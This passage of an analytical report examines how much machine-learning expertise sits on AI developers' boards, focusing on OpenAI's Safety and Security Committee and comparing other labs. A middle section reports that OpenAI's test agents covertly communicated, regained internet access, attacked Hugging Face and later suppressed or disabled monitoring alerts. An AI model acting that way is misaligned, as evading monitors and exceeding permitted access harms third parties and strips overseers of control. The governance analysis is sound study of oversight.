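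It is also unclear which actions relate to "safety and security". Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not published a definition, and asked whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's remit included stolen models, AI agents leaking data, models that help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and effects on users' mental health. No one person could be expert in all of these. Desmond-Hellmann, a physician, has the most obviously relevant background of any director for the mental-health questions, but OpenAI did not name her to the committee.

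The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, so the other directors may be able to reduce its powers after a decision they dislike. The Foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, which implies that it can make such changes. Nine of the eleven directors who would vote on a change also sit on the PBC's board, although they would be bound by the same duty to the mission when voting.

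### The committee's record on releases

The first model that the SSC is known to have reviewed is o1, which OpenAI trained to work through problems at length before answering. In September 2024, four days after releasing a preview version, OpenAI announced that the committee had examined the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit for launch and the results of its safety tests. OpenAI said in the same announcement that the committee would become independent, so Altman may still have been a member during the review. OpenAI did not disclose what the committee asked or whether the answers changed anything.

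For the next twenty months, almost no information was available. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or altered a release, because its proceedings were confidential. On May 12, 2026, he testified under oath that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said it had also unintentionally delayed models "many other times" by asking for more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

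Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the SSC has affected OpenAI's decisions. He was speaking under oath about events he had taken part in, and "final review" is consistent with releases waiting for the committee. The informal delays may be more informative, because a committee that asks for more data has noticed that something is missing from the papers, and an expert director should be good at noticing that. But the published testimony doesn't show who asked. It could have been Kolter, Nakasone with a question about cyberattacks, or Seligman because a report had no conclusion.

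The testimony has other limits. Kolter was a director of the organisation on trial, and evidence of an active safety committee helped its defence. The published extracts do not include the names of the models, the committee's reasons or the length of the delays, which could have been two days or two months. The absence of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for things management was willing to give. Kolter did not describe a long delay to an important product while a competitor was ahead, which would be the hardest case for a safety committee.

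GPT-6 Astra may have been such a case. OpenAI released it two days after assigning it the Critical level in cybersecurity. The SSC has the final say over releases such as Astra's, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch. Given that authority and Kolter's account of normal practice, it would be surprising if the committee had not reviewed Astra, but no public document appears to confirm that it did.

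If the committee did assess Astra's safeguards, its members had to rely on their own judgement more than usual, because they had no written standard for adequacy. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had planned to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing version did not specify safeguards for such a model. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical without having finished the update.

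The members were reasonably well suited to that task. Kolter had studied how to break a model's refusals and Nakasone had commanded US Cyber Command, so they could have questioned both the safeguards and the attacks. An article in The Information, which the coalition cited as rumour, suggested that Astra used a technique that made it more capable and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If that is right, a layperson reading a summary of test scores could easily have missed the trade-off. Christiano joined six days after the release and had no vote on it.

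Less is known about the committee's part in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release it because of safety concerns, explaining that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The SSC may have insisted on this, agreed with a recommendation from management, or not needed to act because management had already decided against release. OpenAI described a related decision that month in a company essay credited to Altman, Brockman and OpenAI. The essay said that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, although this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Both decisions show that OpenAI sometimes accepts a delay for safety, but neither can be credited to the committee without more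 evidence.

### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test for the safety committee than any release. OpenAI had not released the models involved, so the committee's power to halt a launch did not help. Its general oversight of model development and its power to require protective measures did cover those models, but its ability to use either depended on what it knew.

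Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline from OpenAI's reports, an outside investigation and press coverage. On May 12, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another began communicating on an internal message board. An OpenAI team noticed that month that agents working on unrelated tasks were communicating, but did not understand how much it mattered. On June 27, security response staff linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".

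On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. The agents soon found another way to communicate and regained access to the internet. Over the weekend of July 11 about 700 of some 1,200 agents attacked Hugging Face, running code on its servers, stealing credentials and copying private files. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

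Staff therefore had at least three chances to raise the alarm before the attack, in May, on June 27 and on July 4. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This makes the failure seem less unexpected, although warnings are easier to recognise afterwards, and OpenAI's staff were presumably dealing with many other faults at the time.

No public evidence shows whether anyone told the SSC about any of these events before the attack. OpenAI said in its July 21 disclosure that the committee would oversee the investigation, so its members must have known by about then. Kolter had not commented publicly by the time Christiano was appointed, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of its safety practices, according to Сизов.

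If the committee heard nothing until July, Kolter was as uninformed as the outside directors had been about ChatGPT, and his expertise could not help. His rights under the memorandum do not solve this problem, because they entitle him only to the information that the PBC's directors get. If management does not tell those directors about a crashed server, it does not have to tell Kolter either. Management also cannot pass on what engineers have not reported. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, information about the agents never got from the technical team to senior staff, who would have had to pass it on to the directors.

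If the news had reached Kolter, his knowledge of machine learning would have improved the odds of a better decision but not guaranteed one. A machine-learning researcher who learned that agents in separate test environments were sending each other messages would probably have seen at least that the tests were not isolated. But the people who missed the significance in May were technical staff too. Kolter would also have received the responders' advice along with the news, and would have had to overrule people who had looked at the activity themselves.

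In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitored coding agents used inside the company. It later acknowledged that the monitors that read models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce while working, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A director with safety expertise might have asked that spring, without waiting for a warning, which internal tests the monitors covered. A truthful answer would have exposed the gap before anything went wrong. This is the strongest reason to think that expertise could have mattered here, but the committee already had an expert, Kolter, as its chair. The public record does not show whether he asked and OpenAI was slow to act, or whether he never asked.

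Later disclosures suggest that the committee will struggle to stay informed even if everyone at OpenAI tries to help. The Associated Press, citing California's lawsuit, wrote that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Staff who rely on those alerts could give the directors an honest report that left out the most important events. The number of incidents is a problem too. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reported the state's claim that OpenAI had admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing. Part-time directors could not investigate 80 incidents in detail, so somebody has to decide which ones they see, and that person needs to be able to recognise another incident like the message board.

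### The critics' assessment and OpenAI's account

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thought in November 2025 that Kolter was a good choice to run the committee. He told O'Brien that OpenAI's commitments could be "a really big deal" or could "just be the words on paper". That month, the coalition he belongs to set five indicators for the following year, and in September 2026 he and his colleagues went through the agreements clause by clause. The table shows their findings on the clauses that matter most for the SSC, and what has happened since.

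| Commitment | Not For Private Gain, September 2026 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC can require protective measures and halt releases | Compliant | No known change |
| The SSC has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | No public copy of the contract known |
| PBC directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | California has sued over OpenAI's safety practices |
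| The PBC gives the nonprofit the resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | Still disputed |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | Apparently met by Christiano |
| The PBC publishes a report on its mission each year | To be determined | No report appears to have come out |

The finding of compliance on the first line depends on Kolter's testimony and is only as strong as his two formal requests for delay. The finding on the third line is weaker. The coalition argued, with the qualifier "potentially", that the Hugging Face attack called into question whether the PBC put safety first, but an accident can happen even when directors consider only the mission. To show a breach, critics would need evidence that directors knew of a danger and based their decision on commercial pressure, and they have no access to the papers that might contain that evidence.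 The coalition inferred that the committee lacked resources because there was no public sign that it had its own staff.

The coalition is also not neutral, since it campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan and still regards the final version as a major loss for the public. But it credited OpenAI where it found evidence of compliance, and its central complaint is hard to dispute: OpenAI has published so little about the committee that outsiders cannot tell how well it works. OpenAI could publish more without giving away trade secrets.

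The *OpenAI Report Card* described Christiano's appointment as the bare minimum and a possible public-relations move. There is also a small doubt about whether the appointment meets the wording of California's memorandum, which calls for "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. This could be read as a promise to move a sitting director off the PBC's board, which OpenAI has not done. Delaware's version asks only for two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the PBC's board. Even the *Report Card* accepts that Christiano's seat is enough, and his expertise makes him more useful to the SSC than most of the directors OpenAI could have moved.

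OpenAI says its governance is working and improving. The OpenAI Foundation describes the SSC as governing safety and security practices across OpenAI, and presented Christiano as willing to challenge prevailing assumptions. After the attack, the company called it a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more spending on catching misbehaviour, as Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported. It also published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. These are real steps, and OpenAI disclosed more than many companies would about an embarrassing failure, but they concern the agents and the engineers and don't explain what the directors knew.

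Taylor's testimony at the Musk trial is in some tension with the Foundation's description. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety", and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders did not see the nonprofit as an overseer. The question was about research staff, so Taylor may not have been describing the nonprofit's full role. Still, he chairs both boards, and he described the nonprofit's work without mentioning the committee that is supposed to be able to stop the PBC from releasing a model.

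California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued in November. The suit names both the Foundation and the PBC it oversees as defendants. His allegations are untested. According to The Vanguard USA, he alleges in the complaint that OpenAI responded to the subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to obtain the SSC's papers, which would show when the committee first heard about the agents.

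OpenAI could answer that question sooner in the public report it promised under the memorandum. The PBC agreed to report "at least annually" on progress toward its mission, and the first year ended at the end of October 2026. No report appears to have come out by early December. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI might argue that the report is not yet late. The coalition has asked for it to cover when the SSC delayed releases, what part the committee played in the decisions that led to the attack, and how OpenAI kept the committee informed as the earlier incidents came to light.

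## How much technical expertise do other developers' boards have?

OpenAI's two directors with machine-learning expertise are outsiders, and neither can vote on the board of the company that trains the models. At Anthropic, the only machine-learning researcher on the board is the CEO, and the outside directors come from software, finance, investment and medicine. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI train their models inside much larger companies, whose directors also oversee businesses such as search engines, office software, rockets or advertising.

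### Anthropic's directors

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It became a publicly traded company on November 19, 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Its board has seven seats, and Anthropic listed all seven directors in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined. The table applies the same rules as before. Its third column draws on *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong that describes who elected each director before the share sale.

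| Director | Position | Elected by | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | CEO | Common shareholders | Machine learning; safety |
| Daniela Amodei | President and chair of the board | Common shareholders | Adjacent (risk management) |
| Yasmin Razavi | Outside director; investor at Spark Capital | Preferred shareholders | None (investment) |
| Jay Kreps | Outside director; co-founder of Confluent | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Adjacent (software) |
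| Reed Hastings | Outside director; co-founder of Netflix | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Adjacent (software) |
| Chris Liddell | Outside director; former finance executive and White House official | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None (finance) |
| Vas Narasimhan | Outside director; CEO of Novartis | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Adjacent (drug development) |

Dario Amodei clearly has technical expertise. He was a research scientist at Google and then vice president of research at OpenAI. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) described his work as central to methods that train AI systems on human feedback. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and much-cited list of ways machine learning systems can go wrong.

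His sister Daniela was OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, and before that a risk manager at Stripe. According to Observer, her work at OpenAI focused on reducing risk and overseeing operations. She counts here as adjacent because managing people who work on safety is weaker evidence of expertise than doing the work, though someone else could fairly put her under safety.

None of the five outside directors appears to have published machine-learning research or worked on AI safety. Kreps helped create Kafka, a widely used program for moving data between computer systems. Hastings has a master's degree in computer science and, before starting Netflix, founded a company that made tools for finding software faults. Both could ask good questions about how software fails.

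Luke Muehlhauser, an earlier outside director who left the board in 2024, came closer. He had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Kreps joined as he left. The outside directors who have joined since then all have experience running large organisations, but none has a background in AI safety.

Kreps may have left too. He was still on the organisation chart that Palazzolo updated for The Information on May 18, 2026, but in October loops listed only three directors elected by the trust (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) and a vacant fourth seat. No departure seems to have been publicly announced. If loops is right, the trust had then elected three of the six directors, and the CEO could break a tie under the company's rules at the time.

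### Who checks the safety evidence?

According to a Reuters account of Anthropic's prospectus, carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Liddell. So the two directors most directly responsible for safety have no machine-learning or safety expertise. A machine-learning professor chairs OpenAI's equivalent committee, and a former head of alignment research is a member.

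Narasimhan's experience is more relevant than that comparison suggests. Anthropic says he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. A drug company has to show a sceptical regulator that its product is safe enough, using evidence that the company gathered itself and has an incentive to present well. Someone who has spent years on the company's side should know how a favourable result can depend on which trials were run and when they stopped. He could reasonably ask similar questions about a test of whether Claude helps people build weapons. But he would probably need help to notice that a model had seen the test's answers in training, or had behaved differently because it recognised the test.

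The only director who could give him that help is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, which wrote the report. OpenAI's outside directors were in the same position in 2023, when both of the board's machine-learning experts worked under the CEO. Amodei may well be candid, and a CEO who has done safety research can explain a test result better than one who has not. But an outside director who suspected Amodei was wrong could not settle the matter by asking him.

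In other ways, Anthropic's board is much better prepared than the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman, which failed partly because its members had little board experience. Hastings has sat on the boards of Microsoft and Facebook, according to TheWrap's *Reed Hastings Joins Anthropic Board of Directors*, and KSL reports that he is now Anthropic's lead independent director. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. They would be unlikely to remove a CEO without first working out how staff and investors would react.

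### Why Anthropic chose them

Anthropic's public reasons for appointing outside directors rarely include machine-learning knowledge. Daniela Amodei said that Narasimhan had worked in "one of the most regulated industries" and had spent years getting new technology to people safely and at scale. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, said Hastings was appointed for his leadership, philanthropy and commitment to AI's "societal challenges".

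A sensible argument supports these choices, although Anthropic has not put it in quite this form. The company already employs hundreds of people who understand its models, and five of its seven founders have research records in machine learning, so one more researcher at the top might add less than someone who has dealt with a drug regulator. Risk claims also depend on facts outside the model, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of those.

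The argument works if the board's purpose is to advise management. It is weaker if the purpose is to check management, because the researchers who seem to make an expert director unnecessary all work for the people being checked. The share structure makes this problem more pronounced. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use them. The people who control Anthropic therefore have a great deal of technical expertise, while the outsiders who oversee it have none, as far as public biographies show.

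### The trust and its changing members

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could correct this, because it chooses most of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They can elect and remove directors through a single special share held by the trust, which pays nothing and cannot be sold. When TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* described the trust in late 2023, the trust elected one of five directors. By April 2026, it had chosen a majority of the board.

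*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes it as "a group of experts in AI and ethics". Even in 2023, this overstated the trustees' AI expertise, because only one of the five founding trustees was a machine-learning researcher.

| Trustee | Served | Background | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
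| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | Alignment researcher | Machine learning; safety |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Head of RAND, a research institute | Adjacent (security technology) |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of a development charity | None (management) |
| Zachary Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of a charity | None (management) |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | 2023 to present | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Adjacent (public health) |
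| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 to present | Head of a security think tank | Adjacent (national security) |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Former judge on California's Supreme Court | None (law) |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 to present | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Adjacent (financial risk) |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 to present | Physicist at Harvard | Adjacent (physics) |

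Several of these classifications are debatable. Fontaine has worked on foreign and defence policy, so "adjacent" is generous. Like Bernanke, Larry Summers is an eminent economist, and he counted as having no technical expertise when he sat on OpenAI's board. But much of Bernanke's academic work is about how bank failures spread through an economy, which is risk knowledge of a sort.

Christiano, the only machine-learning or safety researcher to have served on Anthropic's oversight trust, left in April 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees one of Anthropic's competitors.

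Cuéllar came nearest to replacing it. He had co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. That work was serious, but it dealt with AI policy rather than how models fail. He also stayed for only seven months. He left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, so he now works for the management he had helped oversee.

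Stubbs is the first physicist on the trust. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. Kahn quoted him saying he uses AI tools in his research every day, and Anthropic pointed to his writing on how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI when a model can give different answers to the same question. He does not count under machine learning, because using a model is different from building or testing one. But a physicist who has measured faint supernovae knows a good deal about errors that look like discoveries, and he is probably the trustee best able to read a Capabilities Report critically.

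The stated reasons for the other recent appointments concern AI's effects on society. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said in Anthropic's announcement that the trust needed people who understood how AI was changing security and the balance of power between nations. Daniela Amodei said Bernanke would help the company anticipate how AI affects "workforces and economies around the world" (Anthropic, 2026).

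Those are important questions, and a machine-learning researcher would be poorly qualified to answer most of them. But Anthropic's description of the trust's structure lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, and the prospectus, as summarised by Financial Express, also names it among the areas that the five trustees are meant to cover. One seat is vacant, and none of the four current trustees covers AI safety. Going by their biographies, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, is right to conclude in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

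How much this matters depends on which of the trust's jobs is being considered. Choosing directors mostly requires judging people, which laypeople do at large companies. But Kahn reported that the trustees also advise Anthropic's leadership on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks. To advise on whether a model is too dangerous to release, a trustee has to assess the evidence, and an economist or a foreign-policy specialist needs a good deal of help to do that.

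The trust could put an expert on the board. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a news aggregator's account of the prospectus, the trust elects three directors directly and nominates a seventh, who needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The founders could therefore block an expert from the seventh seat, but not from the other three. The trust has filled those three seats with Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. It may have looked for a machine-learning expert and found nobody suitable without industry ties, or it may have preferred other skills. Its published reasons for the appointments fit the second explanation better.

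### Companies that own a laboratory

Shareholders of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta elect directors every year to oversee the whole company, of which the AI laboratory is one part. The details below are for the directors elected in 2025.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had the board with the strongest scientific background of the three. Its chairman, John Hennessy, shared the 2017 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on processor design, which is adjacent expertise. Frances Arnold, another director, won a Nobel Prize in chemistry for breeding better enzymes in the laboratory, and has since co-written papers on using machine learning to pick which proteins to test. Those papers are published research on learning systems, so she qualifies under the rules as written. The rules are probably too lenient here, because she used machine learning as a tool for biology,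 and writing those papers would not have taught her much about whether a chatbot's safeguards work.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin was also on Alphabet's board, and Google's first technical report on its Gemini models lists him among the core contributors. He is a controlling shareholder, not an independent director. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was not on the board, so the directors heard from the laboratory through Alphabet's CEO, Sundar Pichai, or by inviting Hassabis to a meeting. The audit and compliance committee, which also oversaw the company's accounts, had the main responsibility for overseeing risk.

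Microsoft's board had no machine-learning researcher. Satya Nadella, the CEO, is an engineer by training, and Reid Hoffman had adjacent expertise, as he did at OpenAI. Most of the other directors had run businesses in fields such as banking, medicines and telecommunications. Microsoft gave oversight of responsible AI to its environmental, social and public policy committee. Mustafa Suleyman did not get a board seat when he joined in 2024 to run Microsoft's consumer AI division.

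Meta's directors included several people who had built important software or hardware companies, among them Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote an early web browser, Patrick Collison of Stripe and Hock Tan of the chip maker Broadcom. All of them count as adjacent. Meta's audit and risk oversight committee handled risk across the company. Alexandr Wang, whom Meta recruited in 2025 to lead its AI laboratory, did not join the board. Mark Zuckerberg, the CEO and chairman, held a majority of the shareholder votes.

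SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, differs from the other three because the head of its laboratory, Elon Musk, is also a director and the CEO of the parent. The other directors can question the person in charge of the models without waiting for an invitation, but they would be questioning the company's controlling shareholder. Running an AI company does not count as machine-learning expertise for Musk, just as it does not for Altman.

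Like Anthropic, the two Chinese developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, MiniMax and Z.ai, are run by people with research backgrounds. MiniMax's founder and CEO, Yan Junjie, worked on computer vision at SenseTime, another Chinese AI company. Z.ai grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, where its CEO, Zhang Peng, had worked.

The table compares boards for which there is enough information about both executives and outsiders. The entries for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta describe their 2025 boards, which later elections may have changed.

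| Developer | Machine-learning expertise among executives and founders on the board | Machine-learning or safety expertise among outside directors | Committee that oversees AI risk | Does the laboratory's head have a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Kolter and Christiano, at the Foundation only | Safety and Security Committee | Yes (Altman) |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | None | Safety and risk committee | Yes (Dario Amodei) |
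| Alphabet | Brin | Arnold, in biology | Audit and compliance committee | No (Hassabis) |
| Microsoft | None | None | Environmental, social and public policy committee | No (Suleyman) |
| Meta | None | None | Audit and risk oversight committee | No (Wang) |

OpenAI is the only developer in the table with outside directors who have studied how AI models fail. This is an advantage, though a recent one, despite doubts about how much information reaches those directors.

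### How common is AI expertise on large companies' boards?

Counts across large American companies suggest that AI expertise on boards is much more common. The accounting firm EY reviewed the documents that Fortune 100 companies sent to shareholders in 2025 and found that 44 percent mentioned AI in describing at least one director's qualifications, up from 26 percent a year earlier. Such a mention does not necessarily mean that the director is an AI expert.

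But EY counted what companies wrote about their directors, and companies have no agreed test for what qualifies as AI experience. A company could mention AI because a director did a doctorate in machine learning, or because the director took a short course, invested in a start-up or ran a retailer that bought an AI system.

The number of AI experts on Anthropic's own board depends heavily on the definition of "AI expertise". If it included having run, managed or invested in a business that makes or uses AI, at least six of the seven directors would qualify: both Amodeis, Razavi through her investments, Kreps and Hastings through their software companies, and Narasimhan because Novartis uses AI to look for drugs. Liddell arguably would too, because of his time at Microsoft. Under the rules used here, one director has machine-learning expertise.

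The rise from 26 to 44 percent is open to the same doubt. Some companies have surely recruited directors who know more about AI. But directors usually serve for many years, and a company can rewrite a director's biography faster than it can replace the director. Investors were asking about AI at annual meetings, so companies had good reason in 2025 to mention experience they would have left out the year before.

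## Can directors without machine-learning knowledge judge capability and risk claims?

Most outside directors of AI developers have never built or tested a model. A critic could argue in four steps that such people cannot judge the claims put to them:

1. Whether to release a model depends on technical claims about what it can do and how dangerous it is.
2. The people who make these claims have a stake in the answer.
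3. Only someone with machine-learning knowledge can check the claims.
4. So a board without that knowledge depends on the people it is supposed to oversee.

The conclusion does not quite follow, even if the critic's premises are true. A board could depend on outside experts instead of management, so the critic must also assume that no such experts are available or that directors cannot tell which of them to trust. Appointing an expert director does not end the dependence either, because the other directors, usually the majority, must then decide how far to trust their colleague.

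### Technical claims from people with a stake

Release decisions depend only partly on technical claims. They also depend on how much risk to accept in return for how much benefit, which is a question of values on which machine-learning researchers have no special authority. A director can also vote against a release for nontechnical reasons, for example because staff skipped a review or delivered the Safeguards Report the night before the meeting.

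A director needs less knowledge to refuse a release than to approve one. To approve it responsibly, a director has to believe that the evidence is good enough, whereas a director who refuses need only say that nobody has made a convincing case. This gives a layperson real power, but a board that refused everything it did not understand would block safe models along with dangerous ones, and would probably give in after a few expensive delays.

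The people who make capability and risk claims usually have a stake in them, since most work for the developer and many hold its shares. *Experts* (Goldman 2001), an article on how laypeople can choose between rival experts, cites a study of published research on cancer drugs. The study found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, but in only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Something other than bias could explain part of the gap, since companies may pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. A director reading one favourable report can't easily tell whether bias influenced its conclusion.

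Outside assessors have less at stake, but they still need the developer's cooperation. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* that auditors whom companies admit voluntarily are "a little bit at the mercy of the company".

The rest of the argument depends on the claim that only a machine-learning expert can check the evidence. A layperson cannot rerun a test or read its logs, and will often fail to notice that a test is missing. But judging whether a source is credible is a different task, and it may not require the source's own expertise.

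### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

The philosopher Goldman imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no time to become an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the two experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two by people who know the field (including the two experts' credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

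Unlike the layperson in Goldman's case, directors often hear from only one expert. By the time a paper reaches them, staff have usually settled their disagreements or been overruled, and management presents a single recommendation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, does not guarantee that a dissenting view within the Safety Advisory Group reaches the board. To use Goldman's methods, a lay board would first have to find a rival expert, perhaps by asking an employee who opposes release to make the case against it.

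A layperson who hears two experts argue can learn from the exchange without following every step. Goldman separates "esoteric" statements, which only people in the field can check, from "exoteric" ones, which anyone can. For example, "the classifier generalises to new attacks" is esoteric, while "the testers had two days" is exoteric and may matter just as much. A layperson can also notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of superior knowledge. But he warns that a quick, smooth manner is a poor guide because people can be coached in it, which matters for boards because the executives who brief them get plenty of practice.

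Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they all relied on the same source. Goldman uses probabilities to show that a second expert's agreement counts only if that expert was more likely to agree if the claim was true than if it was false. Suppose directors start with even odds that a safeguard works, and the safety team would report success in 90 percent of cases where it worked and 30 percent where it didn't. A favourable report then raises the odds to three to one, or 75 percent. If a second team agrees after only reading the safety team's data, and would have agreed whether or not the safeguard worked, the probability stays at 75 percent. If the second team ran its own attacks, and would have been half as likely to agree had the safeguard been faulty, the odds double to six to one, or about 86 percent. So a director who hears that "three teams signed off" should ask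 what each of them did. Directors don't need machine-learning knowledge to ask this or to understand most of the answer.

Directors can get appraisals of experts by asking outside researchers which experts' work they respect. But it is hard to know which skill to ask about, because machine-learning and safety expertise do not always go together. An expert's interests are the easiest of Goldman's five kinds of evidence to find out, but they are little help in choosing between two executives who both own shares. Goldman also warns that a whole field can share a bias, for example if its members exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding. AI developers can gain from making a model sound safe or from making it sound powerful, so directors cannot correct for bias by adjusting every claim in the same direction.

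Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Directors can judge track records better than the jurors Goldman discusses, who cannot investigate a witness's past, because directors serve for years and hear from the same people repeatedly. They could write down what staff predict ("nobody will break this filter within a month") and check it later. The method fails for predictions of catastrophe, since nobody can wait for the outcome before deciding whom to trust.

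*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, questions whether this kind of evidence reliably leads a layperson from doubt to a better-justified judgement. That worry seems fair for a member of the public comparing two scientists on television. It applies less to directors, who can demand documents, question witnesses separately, pay for a second test and postpone the decision.

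### Discussing a field without practising it

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans described a kind of expertise between a layperson's and a practitioner's. People with this "interactional" expertise cannot do the work of a field, as people with "contributory" expertise can, but they have talked with practitioners for so long that they can discuss it as an insider would. Collins himself was an example, having spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves. In one test, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and most of the specialists who compared the answers could not tell which were his.

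If Collins and Evans are right, a director could learn to ask what a good researcher would ask without ever having trained a model. Goldman similarly counts people as "weak" experts if they know the evidence in a field and what its leading researchers think of that evidence, even if their own answers to the field's main questions are wrong.

But Collins needed years of conversation with scientists. A director who attends a handful of meetings a year and talks mostly to executives will learn the executives' vocabulary rather than the scientists'. Spending a day a week with the people who run the tests would be far more useful, but few directors have that much time, and the methods keep changing. Collins's test also measured only the ability to sound like a physicist, which is easier than finding the mistake in a physicist's data.

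### How well do judges screen science?

For decades, American judges without scientific training have decided which scientific testimony to admit, and researchers have measured how well they understand the task. From 1923, federal courts generally admitted scientific testimony if its basis had "gained general acceptance" in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to assess the reliability of the science themselves. It suggested they consider whether a test could prove the theory wrong (falsifiability), whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers (its error rate), and whether the field accepts it.

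*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a stratified random sample of 400 state court judges, chosen to represent state judges nationwide. In the first part, a structured telephone interview, the researchers asked what the judges thought of the *Daubert* criteria and how they would apply them. They then assessed whether the judges' answers showed that they understood the science.

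The judges strongly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only about 5 percent clearly understood falsifiability and only 4 percent clearly understood error rates. They did much better on peer review and general acceptance, which concern what other scientists think of a method rather than whether it works. *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) also notes that judges in earlier research had trouble understanding error rates and used them less than the other considerations.

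This is worrying for lay boards, because AI test results are full of error rates. Judges are also practised at weighing evidence and normally hear from both sides, while lay directors may not have these advantages. But the survey is 25 years old, and a judge who could not define falsifiability on the telephone might still have ruled sensibly after reading both sides' briefs. Judges must also handle subjects from DNA to tyre failures, whereas directors of an AI company can concentrate on one field.

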